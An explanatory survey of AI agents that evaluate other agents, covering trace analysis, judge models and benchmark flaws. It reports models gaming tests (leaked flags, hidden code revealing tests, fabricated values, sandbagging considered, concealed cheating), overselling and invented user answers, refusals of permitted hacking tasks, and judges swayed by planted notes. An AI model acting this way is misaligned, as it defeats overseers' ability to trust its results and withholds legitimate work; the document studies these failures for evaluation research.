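# AI agents as evaluators: reading traces, running tests and comparing experiments

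## What is an evaluating agent, and what can it do that a test script cannot?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling software tools in a loop, reading the result of each call before it picks the next. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and search the web, and someone has to check whether they do this properly. People can read through what an agent did, but runs are long and a developer may have thousands of them. Test scripts are fast, but they check only what their author thought to check. An evaluating agent is an AI agent that uses its own tools to judge the work of another system, called the evaluated agent. It is an attempt to combine some of a script's speed with some of a person's ability to notice problems nobody anticipated.

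### A refund and its trace

Most of the vocabulary fits into one small example. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer support desk where an agent has seven tools, among them one that looks up orders and one that pays money back. The desk has written rules. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm that the order qualifies before any money moves, refund the exact authorised amount, and put nothing in its reply that the earlier steps don't support. Suppose a customer wants her money back for a $40 kettle. A correct run might go like this:

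| Step | Tool call | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_customer | Her account record |
| 2 | lookup_order | One kettle, $40, delivered nine days ago |
| 3 | get_policy | Full refund within 30 days |
| 4 | check_eligibility | Eligible, $40 authorised |
| 5 | issue_refund, $40 | Refund confirmed |
| 6 | reply | Message sent to the customer |

The full record of such a run is its trace, also called a log, transcript or trajectory. It contains the calls and their results, the customer's request, the agent's instructions and often the reasoning text the model wrote before each call. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also includes timestamps, error codes and the amount of text processed.

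The model cannot pay anybody by itself. The scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model, carries out each call and returns the result. Separate software, called the harness, runs the evaluation. It sets up a fresh copy of the desk, starts the agent, saves the trace and calls the scorer, which turns the run into a pass, a fail or a number. When the scorer has to judge quality, it follows a rubric, a written set of criteria for each verdict.

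Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contains a refund evaluation with most of these parts. Its scorer checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. It also requires tool calls that verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation, and it limits the conversation to ten turns. A model with a rubric judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had fetched. Anthropic separates the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a booking agent can say it booked a flight when the database has no reservation.

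If the support agent skips step 4, the payment tool still pays out. Mohammadi deliberately made the desk permissive because a real payments system would also pay out. The customer gets the right sum and the same reply, word for word, so the only sign of the fault is a missing line in the trace.

### Three kinds of evaluator

A fixed check is code that applies the same rule every time. A rule such as "No refund without an earlier eligibility check" is easy to write and always catches the skipped step. Mohammadi wrote eight such rules and planted six types of fault in correct runs. The rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. One missed type was an invented promise at the end of the reply, which went undetected because no rule checked the reply's text. The other was an agent fetching the order a second time when it should have read the policy. Mohammadi later wrote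 a rule that required the full sequence of tools. It caught all 50 of the repeated fetches, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed.

Anthropic warns against this kind of rule because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designer did not foresee. Rigid checks on answers can also reject correct ones. On CORE-Bench, one scorer rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults in the test and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score of its model Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95%.

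A judge model can handle the prose. It is a language model that reads the material it receives and gives a verdict in one call. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under judgement, C is whatever context somebody supplied, such as a rubric or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. Everything depends on what goes into x and C. Mohammadi gave a mid-sized model only the customer's request and the final reply. On faults that left the reply unchanged, it flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the correct runs they came from, so its flags carried no information about the fault. The same model, with every step in front of it and an instruction to check each one, flagged all 200 of those faults and none of 100 correct runs. (It still let most of the invented promises through. Apparently it checked the steps and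 paid little attention to the reply.)

Even a complete trace may not show whether a task succeeded. Suppose the refund tool returned "confirmed" and the bank rejected the payment an hour later. The trace would not show the rejection, but an evaluating agent could check the payments ledger, find that the $40 refund is missing, and investigate why.

You et al. describe evaluation by an agent as a loop. The evaluator starts from a state s₀, which contains the work being judged and any initial context. At each step t it takes an action aₜ, such as a database query, and gets back an observation oₜ. It uses both to update its state, sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), and when it stops at step T it derives the verdict ŷ = g(s_T) from everything gathered. Their definition also requires that at least one action obtain evidence, verify something specific or reassess a judgement in light of another check, and that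 the verdict use the result. Asking a model for the same overall score five times and taking the majority does not qualify.

A script can also query a ledger, and Anthropic's refund scorer does something close to that, but somebody had to think of the ledger beforehand. An evaluating agent can notice something odd at step 2 and choose a check that nobody had listed.

Systems vary in how much of this freedom they give the evaluator. Some evaluators follow a prescribed sequence of checks and are agents only in a loose sense. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating agents, the evaluator receives the trace and a live copy of the environment, and is told to prioritize direct evidence from that environment over the trace's text. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), the evaluator starts without a trace and decides which recorded steps and screenshots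 to open. The evaluator in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) goes further and creates new situations for the evaluated agent. It inspects the scene, plans a probe, runs it and decides. The plan must state beforehand what would count as a pass, a fail or insufficient evidence. At the refund desk, the evaluator might send in a second customer whose return window has expired.

### What the freedom costs

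A fixed check takes almost no computing per run, and a judge model takes one model call. An evaluating agent makes many calls, and the delays add up because later calls depend on earlier results. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reports a worst case of tens of minutes of computing per task in one early study.

Test scripts are also more repeatable than judge models or evaluating agents. A script gives the same answer tomorrow if the environment is the same. A judge model can come close. With random sampling switched off, Mohammadi's reply-only judge gave identical verdicts on all 151 pairs of identical inputs. But among faults that left the reply unchanged, the judge had flagged between 34% and 76%, depending on the type of fault, and after an update to the software that runs the model, it flagged only 20% to 26% with the same prompt. An evaluating agent's results can also vary because it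 chooses what to open, and because the web pages or databases it uses may have changed since the last run.

Evaluating agents are also more exposed to error. A script makes the same mistakes on every run, so a person can find and fix them. Yu notes that judge models tend to favour longer answers and text that resembles their own. Evaluating agents inherit those tendencies, and You and colleagues list other possible errors: the plan can target the wrong claim, a search can return weak evidence, the evaluator can misread a tool's output, and its memory can carry the mistake into later steps. Tools add further risks. An evaluator with full access to the refund desk could pay out a refund by accident, and the material it reads may contain text written to manipulate it.

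An evaluating agent can also reach the wrong verdict when it has the right evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator that checked a database and confirmed that all 200 rows of a migration had arrived. When the researchers added a false sentence saying that an expert had already judged the run inadequate, the evaluator confirmed the same 200 rows but failed the run. Across four models and five datasets, such a note overturned up to 40% of previously correct verdicts.

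An evaluating agent's extra freedom doesn't always justify its drawbacks. You et al. compared evaluators with and without agent features on three benchmarks made of fixed pairs of answers and found no uniform advantage for the agents. This is limited evidence against agents, since a fixed pair of answers leaves them little to investigate, but it does suggest reserving them for cases where the deciding evidence lies outside the supplied text. Anthropic similarly advises using code where possible, models where necessary, and people to validate both.

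### How the field got here

The three kinds of evaluator arrived in roughly this order. Before language models could judge text, researchers scored it with formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases it shares with a reference text. In 2023 several groups showed that a strong language model could stand in for human raters on open-ended answers. Judge models spread quickly, followed by panels of models that debate a verdict. In October 2024 *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposed that agents should judge agents. It reported reliability on a par with human evaluators on code-generation tasks, and appeared at a major machine-learning conference the next year. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) applied the idea to web search. A person who had never reviewed its judge agents checked their rubrics and individual verdicts on 15 tasks. The first version of the survey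 by You and colleagues came out in January 2026 and sorted the systems by autonomy, from fixed workflows to evaluators that rewrite their own rubrics. Practical tools also appeared. The guide by Dubois and colleagues, written partly by staff of the British and American government AI testing institutes, shows how to search traces at scale with Inspect Scout, an open-source library.

### Three jobs and their evidence

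People now use evaluating agents to read traces, test code changes and compare experiments, and what counts as evidence differs from job to job.

The evidence for a claim about a trace is a passage that somebody else can look up. Models that scan traces sometimes report content that is not there, and Dubois and colleagues recommend making them cite the relevant lines. They also recommend checking a sample against human labels, including runs that the scanner did not flag, because otherwise its misses go unnoticed. An evaluator that reports a skipped eligibility check has no line to cite, so it has to show that it checked every step before the refund. Tool calls and their results are also better evidence than the agent's reasoning text, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

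An evaluator can check a code change by running it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, passes a solution only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. The tests used to show that a change worked must fail on the old code, because a test that passes on both versions doesn't show whether the change did anything.

Comparing experiments is harder because agents vary from run to run. If the refund agent handles 16 of 20 cases correctly with a new prompt, up from 14, the improvement may be luck. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time, so a short streak of successes or failures proves little. A difference between two versions is evidence if it is larger than the spread between repeated runs of the same version and all runs start clean under the same conditions. Data left over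 from earlier runs can distort the comparison. Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

### Precision, recall and specificity

Evaluators also make mistakes, and three measures describe them. Recall is the share of real faults that the evaluator flags. Specificity is the share of harmless runs that it does not flag. Precision is the share of its flags that are real faults.

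Recall alone can make a poor evaluator look good. The smallest model Mohammadi tested flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs, so its specificity was zero.

Precision depends on how common faults are. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of correct ones. In the test set, 300 of 400 runs were faulty, so about 85% of its flags were real. Among 1,000 refunds of which 50 are faulty, the same judge would flag about 31 faulty ones and 314 correct ones, for a precision of 9%. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but 100 runs are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, with the same 50 faults in 1,000, only 55% of its flags would be real.

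## What do traces show that a pass or fail score hides?

If a scorer checks only the payments database, a refund agent that pays the correct $40 passes even if it skipped the eligibility check. An agent that refuses to open the case fails, and so does one that pays $400 to the wrong customer. The scores show one pass and two equal failures, so they are a poor guide to which agent a company should use.

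### What people infer from a score

Companies and governments use benchmark scores, the results on a standard set of tasks, to decide which agents to release, fund or buy. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) break that decision into three inferences: that the score reflects what the agent can do, that the ability carries over to real work, and that the agent will use it without causing harm. They argue that each inference can fail in ways that only the traces reveal, and they collected documented failures from several testing organisations.

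Traces can show that an agent scored higher than it deserved because it cheated. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a tool built on a language model to search its old traces for cheating, and had people confirm each successful case. On Cybench, a benchmark of challenges from past hacking competitions, the agent must find a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 found the flag in an online write-up three times, and an older model, o3, did so once. On another benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular software flaw. Instead, it flooded the server with random data, the server went down, and the scorer recorded a success. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, although its tool may have missed cases. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

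A score can also be too low. Kirgis et al. cite a cybersecurity evaluation where just installing missing Python packages raised performance by 10%. They also cite a grading bug on a set of software tasks that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

Even an accurate score may not predict usefulness. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, found that project maintainers would reject nearly half of the code changes that pass SWE-bench. Many of the problems were with readability and the project's own standards, which the tests don't check.

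On safety, Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written policy. The agents violated that policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. One confirmed case of an agent deleting a database is enough to show that it can happen, so a search for such cases should mainly avoid missing any. To estimate how much a habit lowers an agent's success rate, a researcher needs labels with few false positives and few false negatives.

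### Refusals that looked like failures

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a large hidden problem in its own hacking tests. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 traces from nine models by two unnamed developers. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 challenges. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the challenges at least once, and success rose steadily with release date.

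Staff began by reading a sample of failed runs from ten challenges. Some models had refused the task outright, and others had worked for a while, then stopped. To find out how common these behaviors were, they counted messages and tool calls across the full set and searched for stock phrases. They also had a language model label individual messages in a smaller set.

About 30% of the traces from one model, which AISI calls B4, ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in those traces were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically sent these refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its successor, B5, set off the developer's usage-policy warning in 31% of traces. Three other models tended to give up on hard challenges, and one of them summarised its progress and ended with "Thank you for your participation,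 and goodbye!"

The scorer marked all of this as failure, so AISI could not say whether B4 was able to solve the challenges it had refused. AISI counted a challenge as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, so scattered refusals would have lowered B4's score only slightly, but B4 could not solve a challenge if it refused in all ten attempts. AISI did not establish how many more challenges B4 would have solved without the refusals.

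AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the same review, adds that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call every turn. Different prompts might have fixed this, so the agents' scores may partly reflect the setup.

### Faults in half of the airline tasks

Kirgis et al. ran their own study on tau-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra that resembles the refund desk. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, looks up and changes bookings, and follows a policy document. An agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the expected state, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which covers the wider set of experiments.

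The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the benchmark's 50 tasks. They measured pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. If c of an agent's n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c,5)/C(n,5), the share of sets of five attempts that contain only successes. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. Pass^5 is much stricter than AISI's measure, which required only one success in ten attempts.

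The researchers first looked for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents, and for tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones. When a better agent does worse, the answer key may be wrong. The researchers used these patterns to write a rubric, then gave it to two judge models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with the trace of a failed run, the policy and the answer key. The judge first checked whether the agent had broken the policy or ignored the customer's request. If so, the judge attributed the failure to the agent. Otherwise, it looked for a fault in the task and had to cite evidence from the trace.

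People then checked each task by hand. They confirmed faults in 25 of the 50:

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key expects a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The simulated customer confuses the direction of a flight |
| Database or grading error | 8 | The upgrade tool changes the price but not the cabin |

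The judges alone would have removed too many tasks. The human check rejected 12 of GPT-5's 35 flags and 9 of Claude's 33.

After the researchers removed the 25 faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the original benchmark understated the agents' capability by nearly half.

### How much of the rise comes from the selection?

Nearly all of the rise in the average from 20.8% to 40.0% comes from removing 25 tasks that the agents almost never passed. An average of 20.8% over the original 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 tasks passed reliably, and 40.0% over the remaining 25 is equivalent to 10. The removed tasks therefore contributed only 0.4, an average of 1.6% each.

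Removing any 25 tasks that almost every agent fails would have had the same effect, even if those tasks were sound but difficult. No choice of 25 tasks to remove could have raised the average above 41.6%. So evidence that the tasks were faulty has to come from the faults themselves, not from the doubling.

The evidence here is fairly good, because anyone can check whether a policy conflicts with an answer key. *SABER* (2025), by a team at Amazon, had also examined the benchmark, and Kirgis et al. learned of its results only after finishing their own analysis. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis et al. flagged. A random selection of 24 would be expected to include 12 of them. Removing only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged would put the average pass^5 between 33% and 35%, so roughly two thirds of the rise would remain.

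Another limitation of the search affects the 40.0% itself. The rubric required the judges to stop if a run had passed, so they could find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on Tau-Bench's airline tasks. In some of these tasks the correct response is to refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged, as does doing nothing. The agent also scores 38% on pass^5, because it does nothing every time, and this beats the 20.8% average of the 13 models. Some of the successes in the remaining 25 tasks may therefore be undeserved.

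The study shows that about half of the benchmark couldn't measure capability properly. It doesn't show that agents would pass 40% of the faulty tasks if those tasks were repaired. Researchers would have to run the agents on the repaired tasks to find out. The Amazon team released a repaired version, and according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, the benchmark's maintainers added corrected task sets in March 2026.

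Kirgis and colleagues also used the traces to examine whether agents would cope with real customers. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. A judge model counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise ratio, but a gap that large would matter to an airline choosing between the two.

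### What 2,184 traces contained

Traces exposed an error in tau-Bench that could have made scores too high. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in total, and used GPT-5 to search 2,184 traces from four of the benchmarks. They found that one of the agents supplied with tau-Bench had real test tasks among the examples in its prompt. The team had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and discarded all of those results from its benchmark comparison.

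That left 1,634 traces from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published papers). Some agents had taken shortcuts. On CORE-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 ran into errors with a script and edited made-up values into it. In eight AssistantBench cases, an agent came across the correct answer online, for example in a public copy of the benchmark. In at least two of these, the agent didn't use the answer, so a visit to the page doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

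The team also looked for causes of failure. Here are some of the rates at which GPT-5 flagged problems:

| Problem | Benchmark | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an instruction | AssistantBench | 67% | 45% |
| Broke an instruction | CORE-Bench | 63% | 28% |
| Made an error using a tool | SciCode | 98% | 100% |
| Blocked by the environment | AssistantBench | 56% | 2% |
| Blocked by the environment | CORE-Bench | 40% | 11% |

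The last column matters as much as the one before it. Someone who read only the failed SciCode runs might blame tool errors, which appear in nearly all of them, but every successful run had tool errors too. The large gap for blocked runs on AssistantBench is also less informative than it looks, because the rubric flagged a run as blocked only if it ended without a final answer, and such a run can hardly succeed.

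Agents that checked their own work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may help, or easier tasks may also be easier to check. Kapoor et al. acknowledge that they can't tell whether an agent would have succeeded without a given problem. To find out, they would have to restore the run to the moment of the failure, correct the error and let the agent continue, which was beyond their budget. For three of the rubrics, people confirmed between 87% and 100% of the GPT-5 flags they checked, but nobody measured how many problems GPT-5 had missed.

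An agent that politely declines to help gets the same zero as one whose mistake would have been expensive outside a simulation. Gemini 2.0 Flash refunded $200 for a delayed flight when its instructions allowed $100. Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Both examples come from the tau-Bench agent with the leaked test tasks. The leak makes its scores useless, but the models did make these transactions in the simulation. Kapoor and colleagues give no rate for such errors, so the examples show only that they happen.

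### One model, three time horizons

In most of these cases, reading the traces improved the score or at least explained it. But in June 2026, after reading the traces, METR had no usable estimate of a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of scaffold. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

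The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For scale, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

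None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Leaving the run out works if the tasks the model cheats on are similar to the rest, but here it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. Counting the run as a success rewards the model for finding a loophole, which may be a real skill but differs from being able to do days of software work. All three estimates also depend on METR catching the cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success under any of the rules.

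METR considers none of the figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions.)

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes a later AISI study in which all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules of hacking tasks. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026) reports that the models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning text and didn't reliably admit it when asked.

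### Would better benchmarks be enough?

Many of these problems are faults in benchmarks, so one objection to log analysis is that people should simply build better benchmarks. Kirgis et al. accept this in theory, but argue that tasks are getting longer and success harder to define, so even careful designers won't foresee every shortcut an agent may find.

Better benchmarks would reduce the number of faults that traces need to catch, but someone would still have to read traces to find the rest. CAISI saw several models edit the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which never worked because the scorer restores the original files before grading. Running an agent that does nothing was enough to show, without traces, that tau-Bench rewards inaction. But a designer has to know about a loophole to close it, and CAISI learned of several in its own tests by searching traces. The leaked test tasks were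 in the benchmark's official code, and Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for the runs when they discovered the leak from the traces.

The other objection is that outcomes are what matter in the real world. Success by an unexpected route is also a sign of ability, and separate tests can measure safety. GPT-4o's flood of random data supports this objection, since it did take the server down and an attacker wouldn't care how.

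Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so an evaluator needs to know whether a success would survive a small change in the environment. A server that limits incoming traffic might stop the flood, and GPT-4o's success by flooding is no evidence that it could exploit the software flaw instead. How much the method matters depends on the claim. The outcome is enough to show that GPT-4o can take that particular server offline, but the benchmark was supposed to measure something more general.

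For some safety questions, the outcome of a run provides no evidence. Kirgis et al. describe a run in which o3 considered deliberately underperforming on a test of its capabilities and then answered honestly. The answer, and therefore the score, would have been the same if o3 had never considered underperforming.

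## How does an agent read thousands of traces?

AISI had too many traces to read in full, so its staff read a sample and searched the rest for stock phrases. An agent does something similar, because thousands of traces are more text than a model can take in at once. It reads a few itself, has a cheaper model read the others and fill in a table, and then analyses the table. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026), on an attack against a site that hosts AI models, covers over a thousand transcripts, so METR delegated much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

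People want three things from such an analysis. At the refund desk, a manager who knows that the agent sometimes skips the eligibility check may want to know how often. A manager who doesn't know what is going wrong needs a tool that looks for patterns nobody has named yet. And if a customer receives a $400 refund for a $40 kettle, somebody will want to know which step caused it. A tool that counts skipped checks accurately may not help with the other two tasks.

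### Turning a question into signals

The guide by Dubois and colleagues starts with the purpose of the analysis. In their worked example, they ran agents on the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, ten times each, and wanted to know whether anything other than ability had affected the scores. They also wrote down the tools, the prompts, the limits on each run and what the agents knew about being tested. Without these details, an analyst might mistake a run that hit its message limit for one where the agent gave up.

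Next they built a database. They removed empty and incomplete runs, checked that every model had the same number of runs per evaluation and put the labels into one format, which left 1,247 traces from four models. What to remove depends on the question. A crashed run would distort a count of refusals, but someone looking for faults in the environment needs it. The traces also have to contain the relevant facts. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. For example, a log could include every refund an agent made but omit which refunds it had permission to make.

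Someone then has to read a sample of the traces. Dubois and colleagues suggest including both passes and failures, short and long runs, runs that stopped near a limit, and successes with suspiciously few steps, which may be shortcuts. For some traces, reading the start and end is enough. Tool outputs are worth reading too. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed agents a folder path that contained the word "benchmark", and this came to light only later.

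The Cybench scores were lower than expected, and the low-scoring traces suggested why. Some agents had called key steps "too dangerous" and declined to perform them, while others had stopped halfway. The researchers could now narrow their broad question to whether refusals were causing failures, and list signals for a scanner to look for. An explicit refusal might contain "I'm not able to", while in an indirect one the agent might change the subject or work on something else. Some signals are much simpler, such as "command not found" in a tool's output, which is a good starting point for checking whether tools were missing.

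### Why keywords missed refusals

The first scanner searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found a few refusals. When the researchers read the traces, they saw that models refused in many ways, especially across generations, and that some clear refusals contained none of the obvious words. A phrase search suits a model like AISI's B4, which repeated the same apology hundreds of times. But the search can't find an agent that works on something else without saying so, and it can raise false alarms, since an agent that writes "sorry, wrong folder" is still working.

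The researchers replaced the keywords with a model that read the whole trace and chose one of four categories:

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| No refusal | Earnestly tries to solve the task |
| Partial refusal | Refuses to some extent but makes meaningful progress |
| Indirect refusal | Avoids the task without openly refusing |
| Critical refusal | Keeps refusing and never attempts the task |

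They tried this scanner on ten traces, then ten more. The scanner's model sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading, so they changed the prompt to make its role clear. Later, while comparing the scanner's labels with their own, they noticed agents that had abandoned a challenge and blamed an unsolvable task or a broken environment. They added these cases to the indirect refusals.

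Under that revision, an agent that correctly reports a broken environment gets the same label as one that invents an excuse, and broken tasks are common enough for this to matter. A separate category for claims that a task is impossible would let someone check whether those claims are true.

### Design choices and the errors they prevent

Most of the guide's advice on writing scanners responds to a particular error. Every choice also has a cost or a limit, some of which are easy to overlook:

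| Choice | Error or waste it prevents | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Split long traces | The model overlooks or miscounts things in the middle | It may miss a contradiction between two parts |
| Supply the intended solution | A cheating scanner can't tell a shortcut from the proper route | An honest but unusual solution may look like cheating |
| Require cited passages | The model reports something that isn't there | A real passage may not support the claim |
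| Allow an "other" category | The model forces a new behaviour into the wrong label | Someone has to read what lands there |
| Stop at the first detection | The model reads the rest of the trace for nothing | Later behaviour may change the verdict |

Dubois et al. decided against splitting and early stopping for their refusal scanner because a model may refuse at first and comply later. A scanner that stopped at the first "I can't help" would miss partial refusals.

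The right choice is different for overselling, where an agent leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better tested than it is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for this in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Under its rubric, a misleading claim counts even if the agent corrects it a few turns later, so one clear instance is enough to establish overselling. The judge still needs the rest of the trace to rate its severity, because an agent that repeats a false claim after the user has caught it gets a harsher label.

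To detect overselling, the judge model lists the agent's claims, checks the trace for evidence of each and judges whether a reasonable user would be misled. Searching for phrases such as "all tests pass" wouldn't work, because they are often true. If the agent says the tests pass but never ran them, the missing test run is enough to show overselling. In one session, a faulty tool returned sixteen empty answers to questions meant for the user. The agent made up an answer to each and saved them in a file as the user's decisions.

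The researchers developed the rubric over several rounds. Claude Fable drafted it from a short description and annotated examples, and the researchers rewrote it where necessary. They ran it on 100 random sessions and read cases that the judge had flagged as severe. For each severe case, GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a defence of the agent's behaviour before deciding whether to overturn the verdict, and people used the disagreements to improve the rubric. The judge also marks a case as a "tough call" if repeated judgements would split about evenly. In one such case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login it couldn't pass.

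The study found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions in SWE-chat, a public dataset. Most of the extra checking looked for false alarms among the cases labelled severe. The main check for missed cases was a small hand-labelled set, so the true rate could be higher.

### When an agent runs the analysis

A scanner looks only for patterns its author thought of in advance. To find unknown patterns, a system must also come up with its own questions. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI that does this with several agents.

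The system first loads the traces into a table with one row per trace and columns for known facts, such as whether the run passed. Its agents analyse the table by writing Python code. When they need a fact that isn't there, their code can call Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively cheap model, to read each trace and fill in a new column. At the refund desk, the column might be "Did the agent check eligibility before paying?" The agents can open individual traces, but they work mainly from the results and never see most of the text. The trace labels are short because models tend to miscopy long random ones.

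The agents, which run on Claude Opus 4.6, have different roles:

- An orchestrator reads little itself. It sends out the other agents, reviews their findings and decides when to stop.
- Scouts typically look at 50 to 200 traces and propose patterns, with quotations and an estimate of how common each one is.
- Investigators each take one proposed pattern and test it on the full collection or a large representative part. They compare groups, such as passes and failures, and return a verdict of confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

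The final report includes only confirmed patterns, each with a count, cited traces and usually a suggested fix. The orchestrator can send out more scouts after seeing what the investigators found.

Missing steps are hard to find because a search can't match text that isn't there. The scouts are instructed to imagine what an agent would have written if it had done the step, search for that, and compare the traces that contain it with those that don't.

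Proposal and testing are separate steps because a striking pattern in a sample may be a coincidence. But the collections in these experiments had only 236 to 296 traces, so a scout that read 200 had already seen most of the data used to test its idea. The investigators therefore counted more carefully than the scout did, but they didn't test the idea on a fresh set of traces.

One finding covers 112 runs that used Python and got the wrong answer on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions. In 94 of them, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematics. Software can confirm the 112 from the stored scores, but a model has to judge which runs belong in the 94. The pattern also adds little to the fact that the answers were wrong, since working code that gives a wrong answer has usually computed the wrong thing. A more useful finding is that 19 runs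 cross-checked their results and none caught the error, because the checks relied on the same wrong assumptions.

Even an exact count can mislead if nobody compares it with how often the pattern could have occurred. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, analysed traces from ActBench, a set of safety tests in which attackers try to manipulate agents. In 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify, the harmful content had arrived in a response from an online service. But 84.6% of the tasks delivered the content that way, so the 84.9% figure does not show that services are the most dangerous route.

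### Did the reports help?

Manglik and colleagues gave reports to software engineers and measured how much the engineers improved an agent's scaffold. Half received a report from Insights Generator, and the rest received one from Claude Code with sub-agents. The Claude Code setup also divided the work between scouts and investigators, but it had no shared table. The researchers then tested each modified scaffold on held-out tasks.

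| | SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | APEX-Agents (long professional tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers per group | 6 | 8 |
| Original scaffold | 27.0% | 19.4% |
| With the Claude Code report | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| With the Insights Generator report | 57.4% | 20.5% |

The paper's headline figure is the 30.4-point rise on SpreadsheetBench. Some of that rise would probably have happened without a report, since the engineers had 90 minutes, the traces and a coding assistant. No group worked without a report, so the size of that share is unknown, but an automated version of the experiment suggests it could be large. A coding agent that saw neither traces nor a report raised the pass rate from just over 40% to 78%. With reports from Insights Generator, it reached 84% averaged over two trials, and in one of those trials the reports made no difference.

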